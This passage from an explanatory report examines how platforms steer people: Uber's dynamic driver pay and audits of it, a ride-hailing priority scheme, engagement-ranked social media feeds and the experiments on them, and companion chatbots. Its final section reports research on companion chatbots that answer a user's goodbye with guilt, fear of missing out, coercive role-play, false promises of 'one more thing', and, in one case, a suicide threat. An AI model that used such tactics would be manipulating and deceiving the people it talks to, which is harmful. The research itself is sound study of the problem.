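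In February 2024, however, Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, told investors that the company was working on "offering the right trip, at the right price, to the right driver". He spoke of targeting trips to drivers based on their preferences or "behavioural patterns". Uber told Computer Weekly that he meant drivers' preferences, such as liking airport runs or avoiding the suburbs, not setting individual prices.

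Choosing which driver sees an offer first can have a similar effect to setting pay for each driver. Suppose a platform would pay any driver £9 for a trip, but shows it first to a driver who usually accepts such offers. It has used a prediction about her to fill the trip cheaply, without setting an individual price. Drivers who hold out for more pay will see fewer trips, or better ones.

In *On Algorithmic Wage Discrimination* (2023), the legal scholar Veena Dubal named the practice that drivers suspect. Drivers have looked for it by comparing their phones side by side. The public radio station WFDD (2023) describes two brothers who opened the app in the same room and saw nearly identical jobs, with slightly better pay for one of them. In San Francisco Public Press' *Drivers Protest Uber's Black Box Fare System*, drivers report different pay for the same passenger's trip. These tests are good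 evidence that pay differs between drivers but poor evidence of why, since a company varying its offers at random to see what works would produce the same result. Amos Toh of Human Rights Watch told The Markup in 2022 that he had no evidence of Uber learning the lowest rate each driver would take, and that Uber's secrecy made the question impossible to settle.

### The Oxford audit

Binns and colleagues at the University of Oxford got around some of this secrecy by using data protection law, which entitles people to a copy of the data a company holds about them. With Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that campaigns for gig workers, they collected the records of 258 UK drivers, covering more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024. The records included what passengers had paid, so they could calculate the take rate on individual trips.

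| Measure | Before dynamic pricing | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pay per hour logged on, adjusted for inflation | £22.20 | £19.06 |
| Pay per hour driving to or carrying passengers, adjusted for inflation | £37.01 | £35.91 |
| Uber's mean take rate | 25% | 25% |
| Uber's median take rate | 25% | 29% |
| Uber's income per hour of driving, after paying the driver | £8.47 | £11.70 |

The hourly pay figures compare the year before the change with the year after, and leave out drivers' costs, such as fuel and insurance. Pay per logged-on hour fell by 14%, but pay per hour of driving fell by only 3%. The ratio of the two suggests that the share of logged-on time when drivers were busy fell from about 60% to about 53%. More waiting therefore accounts for roughly four-fifths of the fall in hourly pay. In most months since 2023, drivers have spent longer waiting for a job than carrying passengers. Drivers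 told the researchers that Uber had recruited heavily. If so, much of their loss may have come from competition with each other and not from the way Uber calculates its offers.

The take-rate results depend less on how many drivers were working. Under the old system, Uber kept the same percentage of every fare. Afterwards it sometimes kept more than half the fare and sometimes paid the driver more than the passenger had paid. It kept a larger percentage of higher fares, and drivers earned less per minute on those trips. An Uber spokesman had earlier said the company's take rate "remained stable for many years" and the highest reported cuts disappear when averaged over a week. The mean take rate did not change, which supports him, but Uber can keep a larger share of the total money even when that mean stays the same. If Uber keeps 10% of a £10 fare and 40% of a £40 fare, its mean take rate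 is 25%, but it has kept £17 out of £50, or 34%.

That is how Binns and colleagues explain the 38% rise in Uber's income per driving hour. The rise is probably smaller than it looks. The figures appear not to be adjusted for inflation, which was high in those years, and the earlier period begins in January 2020 and includes the worst of the pandemic. That period also ends a year before dynamic pricing began, because Uber's records lacked usable fares for the year in between.

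Of 114 drivers with records for the full year on either side of the change, 93 earned less per hour afterwards and 21 earned more. Their average hourly pay fell from £18.52 to £17.07, apparently before allowing for inflation. Binns and colleagues also show that the two groups had similar pay before the change and diverged after it, which they take as a sign of growing inequality. But they grouped drivers by whether their pay rose or fell, and groups chosen that way would diverge under any pay system.

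The weakest finding is that pay became less predictable. Binns and colleagues trained statistical models on one year's trips, using more than 60 facts about each trip, and tested how well they predicted pay in a later year. On their scale, 1 is perfect and anything below 0 is worse than always guessing the average. Models trained on trips from 2021 scored 0.84 on 2022, whereas models trained on 2022 scored −54 on 2023. Binns and colleagues conclude that what drivers had learned about how much a trip should pay may no longer be useful. But models trained on 2017 scored 0.79 on 2023, and models trained on 2019 scored 0.83 on 2024. If dynamic pricing had replaced the old patterns, these models should have failed too. The −54 may reflect an unstable model, or the changes Uber made to its records in 2022. Pay under the new system does follow patterns, since models trained on 2023 scored 0.89 on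 2024, but a driver who sees only her own trips will find them hard to learn.

The drivers in all of these results were volunteers who had signed up with a campaigning organisation, so they may have been unhappier with Uber than most of its roughly 100,000 UK drivers. The study also had no control group of drivers who stayed on the old system, and passenger demand, traffic and the number of drivers could all have changed at the same time. Binns and colleagues say they cannot isolate the effect of dynamic pricing on pay, waiting or predictability.

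### Later estimates

Uber introduced algorithmic pay in the United States in stages in 2022, so Kala (2025), in *Algorithmic Wage Discrimination*, could compare drivers whose pay had changed with drivers whose pay had not yet changed. The Oxford audit lacked this kind of comparison. Kala finds that the new system lowered average earnings per trip, made pay more individualized and increased inequality between drivers, but also matched drivers to trips more efficiently. The worked example also shows fewer wasted trips and a smaller share for drivers.

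Consumer Reports, an American consumer organisation, had volunteers request rides and matched them with drivers it had recruited. Uber and Lyft kept between 43% and 49.5% of each fare. In its *Comment on Consumer Reports Study* (2026), Uber calls this a small-scale experiment with a flawed method and attributes the differences in passengers' fares to changing market conditions, "not personalization". The American take rates are well above the mean in the Oxford audit, but a test at one point in time cannot show whether separating pay from fares caused them.

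In September 2026, Worker Info Exchange International sued Uber in Amsterdam on behalf of drivers in seven European countries. According to TaxiPoint's *Uber faces collective action over dynamic pay*, the consultancy Oxera calculated for the claimants that affected UK drivers had lost an average of £5,300 a year since 2021, and £3.44 an hour in real terms. The hourly figure is slightly above the £3.14 in the Oxford audit, but it is not an independent check because the organisation bringing the case paid for it. Uber has categorically rejected the allegations, as MLex reports in *Uber faces GDPR lawsuit over AI pay algorithm for drivers* (2026).

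### Accepting whatever comes

*The human price of dynamic pay* (2026), by the TUC, Britain's federation of trade unions, collects interviews with 11 platform workers. The TUC wants the government to end dynamic pay, and Worker Info Exchange supplied some of the interviews, so they cannot show how common the workers' experiences are. They are more useful for showing how drivers respond to an offer they cannot check.

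Mehmet, who has driven for Uber in London for almost nine years, says he is now offered £6 or £7 for journeys that could once have earned him £15. He has about six seconds to decide on each offer. He used to go out to earn a certain amount, but now, he says, "I am leaving it to fate". Khurram, another London driver, accepts nearly every job, including many that he thinks do not cover his costs, because he expects someone else to take any job he refuses.

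Drivers also worry that if they refuse one trip, they will not be offered the next. One told Binns and colleagues that after turning down two jobs and then hearing nothing, he would wonder whether the system was ignoring him and take the next offer "whether it suits me or not". Uber has said that it ignores acceptance rates when it calculates fares, but that statement did not cover how it chooses who gets the next trip. A driver who suspects that refusals are penalised will act as if they are, even if they are not. Uber could remove the suspicion by publishing its rule, but if the rule does not penalise refusals, drivers would then turn down more of the low offers.

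### The same rates but different trips

Another ride-hailing company steers its drivers with a rule it discloses to them. In *Driving the Drivers*, Chen, Luo and Yuan (2024) studied a large company in Asia that they call Platform X. All its drivers work under the same fare schedule and receive 79.1% of what passengers pay. The company rewards some drivers with priority when it assigns trips. Drivers earn points for their work over the previous thirty days, with more points for hours when the company is short of drivers. The app shows each driver her score, how it compares with other drivers' scores in the city, and the formula used to calculate it.

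An earlier version of the paper, by Chen, Luo and Yuan (2022), uses an example to explain why a company would do this. Four passengers want a trip in the morning and two want one in the afternoon. Each trip earns the driver $1 and the platform $1. Jack and Rose are both willing to work in the morning. Rose will not work in the afternoon at any realistic price, and Jack has something else to do then that is worth $3 to him.

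If the platform shares the morning trips equally, Jack does two of them and takes the afternoon off, which is worth $5 to him in total. Working all day would be worth only $4. Suppose the platform instead gives him three morning trips if he also works in the afternoon, and only one if he does not. Working all day is then worth $5 to him and taking the afternoon off is worth $4, so he works all day. The platform serves six passengers instead of four and earns $6 instead of $4.

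Jack ends up with $5 either way. Rose loses a morning trip, so the drivers together are $1 worse off, while the platform earns $2 more and two more passengers get a ride. Part of Jack's incentive to drive in the afternoon came from the morning trip Rose lost. Surge pay would also have brought him out, but it would have raised the afternoon fare.

Chen and colleagues analysed records of every completed trip in one city in December 2018, covering about 40,000 Platform X drivers. They classed drivers as favoured if they had worked at least two consecutive hours at midday or at night on eight or more of the month's 21 working days. Favoured drivers earned about 8% more per hour than others working at the same time. They received 7.1% more trips per hour and spent 10.5% less time waiting. The gap remained when Chen and colleagues compared drivers in the same square kilometre, and they found no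 sign that favoured drivers did better by driving faster or choosing trips more cleverly.

Chen and colleagues then estimated what would happen if the company stopped favouring anyone. With fares unchanged, fewer drivers would work in the hours when they are scarce. Platform revenue would fall by 12%, and total surplus, which counts passengers, drivers and the company together, would fall by 7%. Drivers who switched to more flexible hours would gain 3.5%. These figures come from a model of driver and passenger behaviour, not an actual policy change, and they depend heavily on the assumption about fares. If the company could raise fares in response, it would raise them by 7.79%, and the loss of total surplus would shrink to 1.42% in the 2022 version.

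Platform X's steering lowers fares for passengers and gives better trips to drivers who would work long hours anyway, many of whom have moved to the city from elsewhere. Drivers who want to choose their own hours are worse off. They know exactly how the company ranks them, but they can do little with that knowledge because Platform X has more than 90% of the city's ride-hailing market.

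## Social media feeds ranked by predicted engagement

Social media companies neither pay nor charge most of their users, so they steer mainly by choosing what users see. People on Twitter (now X) write about 400 million posts a day and each read only a few hundred, according to *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* (2025). Most large platforms choose which posts to show each person by ranking them by predicted engagement. Engagement means activity the company can measure, such as clicks, likes, replies and time spent.

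### How the ranking works

The platform's software first collects candidate posts, some from accounts the user follows and some from strangers. For each post, a model trained on past behaviour predicts the probability that the user will take each of several actions, such as liking it, replying to it or reporting it. The software multiplies each probability by a weight the company chose, adds up the results and sorts the posts by their totals.

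In 2023, Twitter became the first major platform to publish the weights its ranking algorithm gives to predicted engagements. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan considers the weights more revealing than the code released alongside them, because they show which behaviour the company wants. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) reports a further release in January 2026, and X still describes a post's final score as a weighted combination of predicted engagements. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's review of a later version of the code, counts about sixty predicted actions. A like has a weight of 0.5, a reply 5 and a report −234. The report weight applies to the predicted chance that a particular user will report the post, which is usually tiny, so one actual report does not cancel 468 likes.

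Here is how those three weights would rank three posts for one user, with invented probabilities.

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Chance of a report | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An insult aimed at the party she votes for | 2% | 8% | 0.01% | 0.39 |
| A friend's holiday photo | 40% | 3% | 0% | 0.35 |
| An explanation of a new local tax | 20% | 1% | 0% | 0.15 |

The feed ranks the insult first because she is likely to argue with it. If someone asked her that evening which post she was glad to have seen, she would pick the photo. The negative weight on reports gives her some protection, since the photo would rank first if her chance of reporting the insult were above about 1 in 3,900. But if she tends to argue and never reports posts, the software will keep showing her posts that provoke arguments.

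### Why companies rank by engagement

Social media companies earn most of their money from advertisers, who bid for space between posts. A company therefore wants users to stay a long time and come back the next day, but the software can't use such a distant goal to choose which post to show next. Likes and replies are more useful for this choice because they arrive within seconds and each belongs to a particular post.

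The company also needs people to keep making posts, and it rewards them with an audience. Chen, Li and Preuss (2026), in *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms*, model a platform that sells advertising and cannot pay creators. It does best by showing some viewers posts that are worth less to them than the attention they take, because a bigger audience motivates creators to make better posts, which attract more attention overall. A viewer can lose from one of these recommendations and still gain from better posts in the rest of her feed. If the platform can pay creators, higher advertising revenue leads it to rely more on payment and less on unwanted recommendations, which can make feeds more relevant.

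### Impulse and reflection

Maximising engagement can go wrong even for a company that cares only about its users. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares such a company to a party host who refills a bowl of potato chips after noticing that a guest has emptied it. Refilling the bowl would probably have been right if it had held salad, but the guest may have been hoping that the host would take the chips away.

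In their model, each user has an impulsive self and a reflective self, and her welfare is what the reflective self gets. Each post costs her 1 in time she could have spent elsewhere. While she is still interested, a post is worth v on average, and after each one she remains interested with probability q. Once she has had enough, further posts are worth nothing to her. But each post has a probability p of catching her impulsive self, which moves on to the next before the reflective self can close the app. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the "moreishness" of the content. If she visits at all, then on average

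posts read = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

user surplus = (v − 1)/(1 − q) − p/(1 − p)

The reflective self knows all this and stays away if the surplus would be negative. Suppose v = 2 and q = 0.9.

| Moreishness, p | Posts read | User surplus |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 1 |
| 0.909 | 20 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 0 (she stays away) | 0 |

If a company keeps making its feed more moreish, a user's engagement will rise steadily until she suddenly quits. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that this is why people who delete their accounts are often the ones who used them most. The company could also have got her to read 20 posts by choosing ones that held her interest for longer (q = 0.95) and were not moreish (p = 0), which would have given her a surplus of 20. The company's records of session length would be the same whether she gained 20 or nothing.

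The user ends up with zero, as in the earlier example of an operator that earns a commission. The operator in that example withheld information, whereas this user knows exactly what she is getting but cannot stop in time. A user who underestimated how hard it would be to stop reading would do worse. At p = 0.95 she would visit, read 29 posts on average and lose 9.

Moreish content can be good for the user, because posts that appeal to impulse may also be more enjoyable. If the average value of a post rises with moreishness, so that v = 2 + p, her surplus is highest at p = 0.68, when she reads about 12 posts. Engagement and welfare rise together up to that point, so giving some weight to engagement helps her. But engagement is highest at p = 0.95, when she reads about 30 posts and her surplus is again zero, so maximising engagement removes the benefit.

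### What Twitter's ranking selected

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of whether users would choose the tweets that Twitter's algorithm chooses for them. Over two weeks in February 2023, the researchers studied 806 American Twitter users, using a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each user. They also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Users then rated all the tweets in random order, saying what emotions each tweet expressed, how it made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

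The ranked tweets expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations (a measure of how much the tweets ordinarily vary). They were also more partisan and more hostile to the other political side, each by 0.24 standard deviations, and made readers feel worse about that side, by 0.17 standard deviations. Among political tweets alone, the difference in expressed anger was 0.75 standard deviations.

With the ranked feed, users felt a little happier, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious. Milli and colleagues had predicted that it would make users happier and less angry, because they expected a company that tests its ranking to want people to leave in a good mood.

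Twitter's own tests had found that ranking made people spend more time on the site. Overall, users liked the ranked tweets slightly more than the recent ones, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they liked the ranked political tweets less, by 0.18 standard deviations. The gap between what users want and what engages them therefore seems to arise mainly with political content.

Participants rated about twenty tweets at one moment, so the ratings cannot show lasting effects. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general. But the comparison accounts for whom each user follows, which earlier studies of angry posts mostly did not. If anything, it may understate the effect of ranking, because people who have learned that anger gets attention will write angrier tweets, which also appear in the unranked feed.

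A later study points to replies as a likely cause. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, asked 715 American users of X about their basic values, such as tradition or caring for others, and used a language model to identify the values expressed in their feeds. The accounts people followed tended to share their values (average correlation 0.30), but the posts that the algorithm promoted from those accounts tended to go against users' values (−0.15). Likes and reposts mostly matched users' values, but replies matched them much less well, and Democrats on average replied to posts that went against theirs. Replies made up only 6.8% of the engagement, but X has weighted a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like.

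Epstein and colleagues suggest a loop in which users argue with posts they dislike and the algorithm responds by showing them more such posts. They have not tested this experimentally, and their engagement data come from only 149 people. In a replication, the promoted posts again conflicted with Democrats' values but agreed very slightly with Republicans'.

### Experiments that changed the feed

Changing people's feeds is a better way to test how the feeds affect them. In the summer of 2024, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used a browser extension to reorder the X feeds of 1,256 Americans for a week (*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, 2024). For some users, the extension pushed down posts that expressed hostility to the other party or contempt for democratic norms, and for others it added more of them. Control groups kept their usual feeds.

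Users who saw fewer of these posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a 100-degree scale, and those who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues compare the size of each change to about three years of the long-term rise in hostility between American parties. While scrolling, users who saw fewer of the posts also felt less angry and those who saw more felt angrier, by about 5 points out of 100, but a survey at the end found no lasting difference in their emotions.

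Neither change had a statistically significant effect on time spent, likes or reposts, which suggests that X could calm its feed without losing much engagement. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for the effect on users' feelings. Users reposted 0.46% of posts in the calmer feed and 0.74% in its control group. The experiment was too small to distinguish that gap from chance, but it would matter to a company if it were real.

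During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, replaced some users' ranked feeds with chronological ones. Those users engaged less, but the researchers detected no change in their political attitudes or polarization.

In 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X to the ranked or the chronological feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). Like Meta's users, people who switched from the ranked feed to the chronological one showed no significant change in their political views. But people who switched from the chronological feed to the ranked one became more engaged, and more conservative on several questions. They were 4.7 percentage points more likely to put Republican priorities such as immigration and crime first, and 7.4 points less likely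 to have a favourable view of Ukraine's president.

Part of the reason seems to be that the ranked feed led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after the ranking was turned off. Switching a feed off therefore shows little about the effect of first switching it on. The two groups may also differ in other ways, since the chronological users had switched away from X's default setting before the experiment began.

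X may not have intended any political effect. Epstein and colleagues found that the posts that attract the most engagement across the platform fit Republicans' values better than Democrats', so ranking by engagement could by itself favour conservative content. Gauthier and colleagues found no significant effect on some outcomes, namely party loyalty, hostility between parties and life satisfaction.

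### Training the feed

A user who dislikes her feed can try to train it by ignoring what she doesn't want. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) shows how far ahead she has to plan to benefit from this. As in the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, her reflective self decides whether to start something, but her impulsive self decides how long she stays. The algorithm can offer tempting or worthwhile content. Tempting content keeps everyone engaged for longer, so the algorithm shows it unless it learns that this user will refuse it.

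Suppose tempting content is worth 8 to her each time and worthwhile content 10. If she refuses the tempting content, she loses 8 now and gains 2 on each later occasion, when the algorithm offers her something better. She needs four later occasions to recover the 8, so refusing pays only if she plans more than five steps ahead, counting the one she gives up. In general, her horizon must exceed

(value of worthwhile content) / (value of worthwhile content − value of tempting content)

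If tempting content were worth 9, she would have to plan more than ten steps ahead. Training the feed therefore takes the most patience when the tempting content is nearly as good as the alternative, which is also when she has the least to gain from it.

A user with a shorter horizon accepts all the tempting content, so the algorithm has no incentive to offer her anything else. In Shirali's terms, the algorithm has aligned her to its objective, even though users in the model have the advantage of committing to a strategy first. The threshold stops applying to her only if enough other users share her tastes, because the algorithm then predicts refusals and shows worthwhile content from the start. The same reasoning applies to chatbots that developers train on user approval.

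A "not interested" button makes this easier, even if it takes some effort to use, because the user can signal her preference without giving up tempting content completely. If pressing the button lowers her payoff by 1 and tempting content holds her twice as long as worthwhile content, the threshold falls from 5 steps to 3.5. Users of real feeds probably need more patience, because Shirali assumes that users know what each kind of content is worth to them and that the algorithm already knows how each type of user behaves.

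### Content that looks good at first

Users often do not know what a product is worth to them until they try it, but the platform has already watched thousands of similar people try it. *A Model of Behavioral Manipulation* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2023) examines when that knowledge harms the user. The model covers products with prices, but the paper's examples include streaming platforms that estimate which videos a viewer will find most addictive.

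Each product in the model is good or bad. A bad product usually disappoints the buyer after a while, but some bad products, such as a credit card with delayed charges, are "glossy" and do not disappoint her until the gloss wears off. The platform uses data on similar customers to learn which products are glossy for her. She is a naive user, who learns rationally from her own experience but does not realise what the platform knows.

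Suppose that out of 100 products, 50 are good, 25 are bad but glossy, so they look good at first, and 25 are bad without gloss. A platform that steered a user away from the glossy ones would raise her chance of getting a good product from 50% to 67%. If gloss wears off quickly, the platform gains little from glossy products because she soon finds out and stops buying, and the platform's extra data leave her better off on average. The data leave her worse off if gloss lasts, because every purchase that doesn't disappoint her raises her opinion of the product, and the platform can keep selling it to her at a good price.

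When gloss lasts, a larger range of products makes users worse off, because the platform is more likely to have a glossy one to offer. With the proportions above, the chance of having at least one glossy product rises from 25% with one product to 94% with ten. More choice and better data would both help users under value-based steering, but they make mistake-based steering more effective.

As in the commission example, users are harmed only if they don't understand the platform's policy. The model cannot show how long gloss lasts on any real platform, so it does not establish that today's feeds leave users worse off.

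### The platforms' defence

Platforms can reply that engagement is good evidence of what people want. Economists generally trust what people do more than what they say, because survey answers may not predict behaviour. Evidence from X partly supports this argument, since users liked the ranked tweets slightly more overall and their likes and reposts fitted their values. The problems come mostly from political posts and replies, and a company could address them by changing a few ranking weights without abandoning engagement.

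Companies also ask users directly about the posts they see. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham et al., 2024) reports on a workshop of 18 specialists, including people from seven major platforms. As Milli and colleagues summarise it, the group agreed that many platforms already predict how users would answer questions such as "How interested are you in this post?" and use the predictions in ranking. The group also agreed that this can make users more likely to keep coming back, which would give companies a commercial reason to do more of it. These conclusions are based on the participants' hands-on experience, not on new measurements, and many of the participants worked for the companies concerned.

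Few users answer surveys, so engagement still dominates the ranking. Users may also ask for content that is bad for public debate. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked users' tweets by what they said they wanted, the feeds were less angry and less partisan, mostly because they contained fewer tweets from the other side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. The study had only about twenty tweets per user to rank, and a platform with millions of tweets might find civil posts from opponents that users would welcome.

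Users also have some controls, such as "not interested" buttons and, on X, a chronological feed. About a quarter of participants in Gauthier and colleagues' experiment were already using the chronological feed. The rest may have preferred the ranked feed or never changed the default. Milli and colleagues cite studies in which people who used the controls often struggled to get the recommendations they wanted.

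### The addictive design trials

American courts have begun to decide whether companies are liable for designs that keep people engaged. On 25 March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and Google's YouTube had harmed a young woman who said she became addicted to their platforms as a child. The award was $6 million, according to Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*. Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026) reports that campaigners celebrated both this verdict and one in New Mexico the day before.

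The jury held Meta and Google liable for harming the woman's health "by designing their services to be addictive", according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026). In June, the judge refused to overturn the verdict. Meta appealed in July and disputes the finding that it set out to hook young users without concern for their well-being, according to Associated Press' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026). ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) reports that YouTube appealed a few days later.

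The verdict concerns one person who used the platforms as a child, while the ranking experiments measured average effects on adults over a few weeks. A few users could be seriously harmed even if the average effect on life satisfaction is near zero, but a jury's finding about one user cannot show how common such harm is.

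## Companion chatbots that answer a goodbye with a plea

A companion chatbot plays a friend, partner or mentor. Some apps, such as Replika, give each user one character to get to know, while others, such as Character.ai, offer millions of user-created characters. A social network can hold a user's attention with other people's posts, but a companion app offers little besides conversation. The chatbot's replies are therefore both the product and the operator's main way to steer users.

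### How the apps earn money

Companion apps sell subscriptions, extras and advertising. Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Games with My Heart*, recorded what a new user encountered in five popular apps in November 2025. All five had an in-app currency, which users spend on items for the character or on better AI-generated content. HiWaifu played a full-screen video advertisement every time the user opened a chat. Linky gave out free currency each day on its subscription sales screen, so users who collected it also saw the offers.

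More visits bring in more advertising revenue fairly directly. But a subscriber who has already paid costs the operator more in computing the longer she chats, and her conversations are valuable mainly because they may lead her to renew or buy extras. Conversation length is a proxy for revenue, as engagement is on a social network, but a rather loose one for subscribers.

The moment of leaving matters because users often announce it. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) searched three collections of conversations for 60 expressions such as "goodbye" and "gtg". They found at least one of these in 23.2% of 2,650 conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, in 11.5% of 20,810 with the wellness app Flourish, and in 11.8% of 2,198 from an earlier experiment on loneliness. The share rose to more than half among the longest conversations,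 partly because a long conversation has more places where such an expression can turn up.

A user who says goodbye to a chatbot is still there to read the reply, unlike someone who closes a web page, who is gone before the operator knows. In Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025), De Freitas describes the goodbye as a moment that an app that makes money from engagement is "tempted to leverage".

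### Six answers to a goodbye

De Freitas and colleagues then tested how six widely used apps respond when a user says goodbye. They had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, play the user for four rounds of small talk, then sent a stock goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now". They collected 200 replies from each app, 1,200 in all. Two of the researchers sorted the replies by hand and found six tactics.

| Tactic | Example | Share of manipulative replies |
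|---|---|---|
| Premature exit | "You're leaving already?" | 34% |
| Emotional neglect (leaving hurts the chatbot) | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% |
| Pressure to respond | "Why? Are you going somewhere?" | 20% |
| Fear of missing out | "I took a selfie today … Do you want to see it?" | 16% |
| Physical or coercive restraint | The character grabs the user's arm: "No, you're not going." | 13% |
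| Ignoring the goodbye | The chatbot carries on with the conversation | 3% |

(The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies used more than one tactic.)

PolyBuzz used at least one tactic in 59% of its replies, Talkie in 57%, Replika in 31%, Character.ai in 26.5% and Chai in 13.5%. In the paper's latest version, the counts for all five apps add up to 374 of 1,000 replies, or 37.4%. The first version reported 43%, which is the average without Chai and may have been calculated that way.

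The sixth app, Flourish, produced no manipulative replies out of 200. De Freitas and colleagues included it as a contrast and expected this result. Flourish is a public benefit corporation, concentrates on mental health and sold no premium extras at the time. It proves that a companion chatbot can let users leave without manipulating them, but it is weak evidence about why the others don't. Flourish differs from them in many ways besides its business model, and the rate of manipulative replies varies far more among the five commercial apps than it does between Chai and Flourish.

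The rates also depend on what counts as manipulation. A friend might ask "Are you going somewhere?" without meaning to manipulate anyone. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), an evaluation of AI assistants, uses an even stricter standard. Its list of engagement hooks includes cliffhangers and guilt, but also "Feel free to reach out anytime", which many people would consider polite.

### What the replies do to people who are leaving

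Three experiments then tested the tactics on more than 3,300 American adults. In the first, 1,161 people chatted for 15 minutes with a chatbot called Jessie. The software had them send a goodbye, and Jessie answered with either a neutral farewell or one of five tactics. The researchers did not test ignoring the goodbye. Participants could end the chat with a clearly visible button or stay for up to ten more minutes. The last column below comes from a separate experiment, in which people rated how likely they would be to quit an app that gave such a reply.

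| Jessie's reply | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds spent afterwards | Intention to quit (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Fear of missing out | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Physical or coercive restraint | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Pressure to respond | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Premature exit | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Emotional neglect | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

All five tactics kept people longer. The most effective, "before you go, I want to say one more thing", produced the paper's headline figure, an increase in activity of up to 14 times. That figure is so large because people who got a neutral farewell sent almost nothing, about one message for every four people. In absolute terms, the best tactic added about three messages, 15 words and 82 seconds per person.

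Much of this extra activity was participants trying again to leave. De Freitas and colleagues read 250 conversations in which the participant had written back, 50 for each tactic. In three-quarters of them, the participant repeated that they were going. Some were blunt, including one who wrote, "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol", but in 43% of the conversations the participant answered politely, as if to avoid hurting the chatbot's feelings.

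Participants also rated how they felt when they read Jessie's reply. Curiosity helped explain why people stayed for the "one more thing". After every tactic, anger explained some of the extra messages and words but none of the extra time, which is consistent with people sending a quick retort. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained any of the effect. A second experiment, with 1,160 people, compared only the "one more thing" reply with a neutral farewell. Curiosity rose from about 51 to 68 on a 100-point scale, while how much people expected to enjoy continuing stayed at about 57. The tactic worked equally well after 5 and 15 minutes of conversation.

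People gave these ratings after the chat, so some may have reported curiosity to explain to themselves why they had stayed. Still, the finding on enjoyment matters for user surplus because it suggests that people did not expect to enjoy the extra minutes. The tactic comes close to mistake-based steering because the "one more thing" usually doesn't exist when the chatbot promises it. A chatbot composes each reply only after the user's next message.

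The participants were also following the software's instruction to leave. Real users may be harder to delay if they have a train to catch, or easier if they have talked to the same character every night for a year.

### What the tactics cost the operator

In the final experiment, 1,137 people imagined using an app from a fictional company and read one goodbye and the chatbot's answer. The needy and coercive replies raised their intention to quit by more than 20 points. These replies also made them more likely to warn others about the app and to think the company deserved to be sued. The "one more thing" reply had no significant effect on any of these measures, so the tactic that kept people longest was also among the least damaging to the operator.

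In Karpas's *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* (2026), De Freitas attributes this to people not being very good at detecting the fear-of-missing-out tactic. His own data suggest a slightly different explanation, since participants did rate that reply as more manipulative than a neutral one, but not objectionable enough to leave over. A later summary of the research, HBS AI Institute's *The Prompt* (2026), adds that curiosity is less effective at keeping people talking when they sense an intention to manipulate them.

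An operator that tested these replies and counted only messages would adopt all five. If it also counted cancellations, it would probably drop the begging and keep the cliffhanger. However, what people say they would do with an imaginary app is a poor guide to whether they would cancel a real one, and no one outside the companies has measured actual cancellations.

### Users who stay for months

Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, interviewed 16 people who had begun romantic relationships with chatbots as young adults. Some of the relationships had lasted more than a year, and 13 of the participants shared parts of their chat histories. One woman had decided to delete her app after an exam, but the chatbot's farewell made her "second-guess everything". Another wanted to end her relationship with a character that had become possessive, and the character threatened to kill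 itself. She said this left her afraid to try such a relationship again.

Often the plea came before any goodbye. When one man said he was tired of studying, his companion asked whether he would stop talking to it once his life got better. Another repeatedly asked a woman whether she really loved it. Chen and Hiniker call such designs "relationship-based deceptive patterns" because they exploit people's impulse to look after a relationship. Their sample is small, and they approached some participants because of posts about their experiences, so the study cannot show how common this behaviour is.

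Cancelling a subscription threatens an operator's income more than logging off for the night. Rauh and colleagues told each of the five apps in their study that they were going to unsubscribe and delete it, and most of the characters expressed sadness or asked them to justify the decision. Nomi's answer began, "Wait, please don't go!" They sent each app only one such message, but the replies resemble those in the farewell audit.

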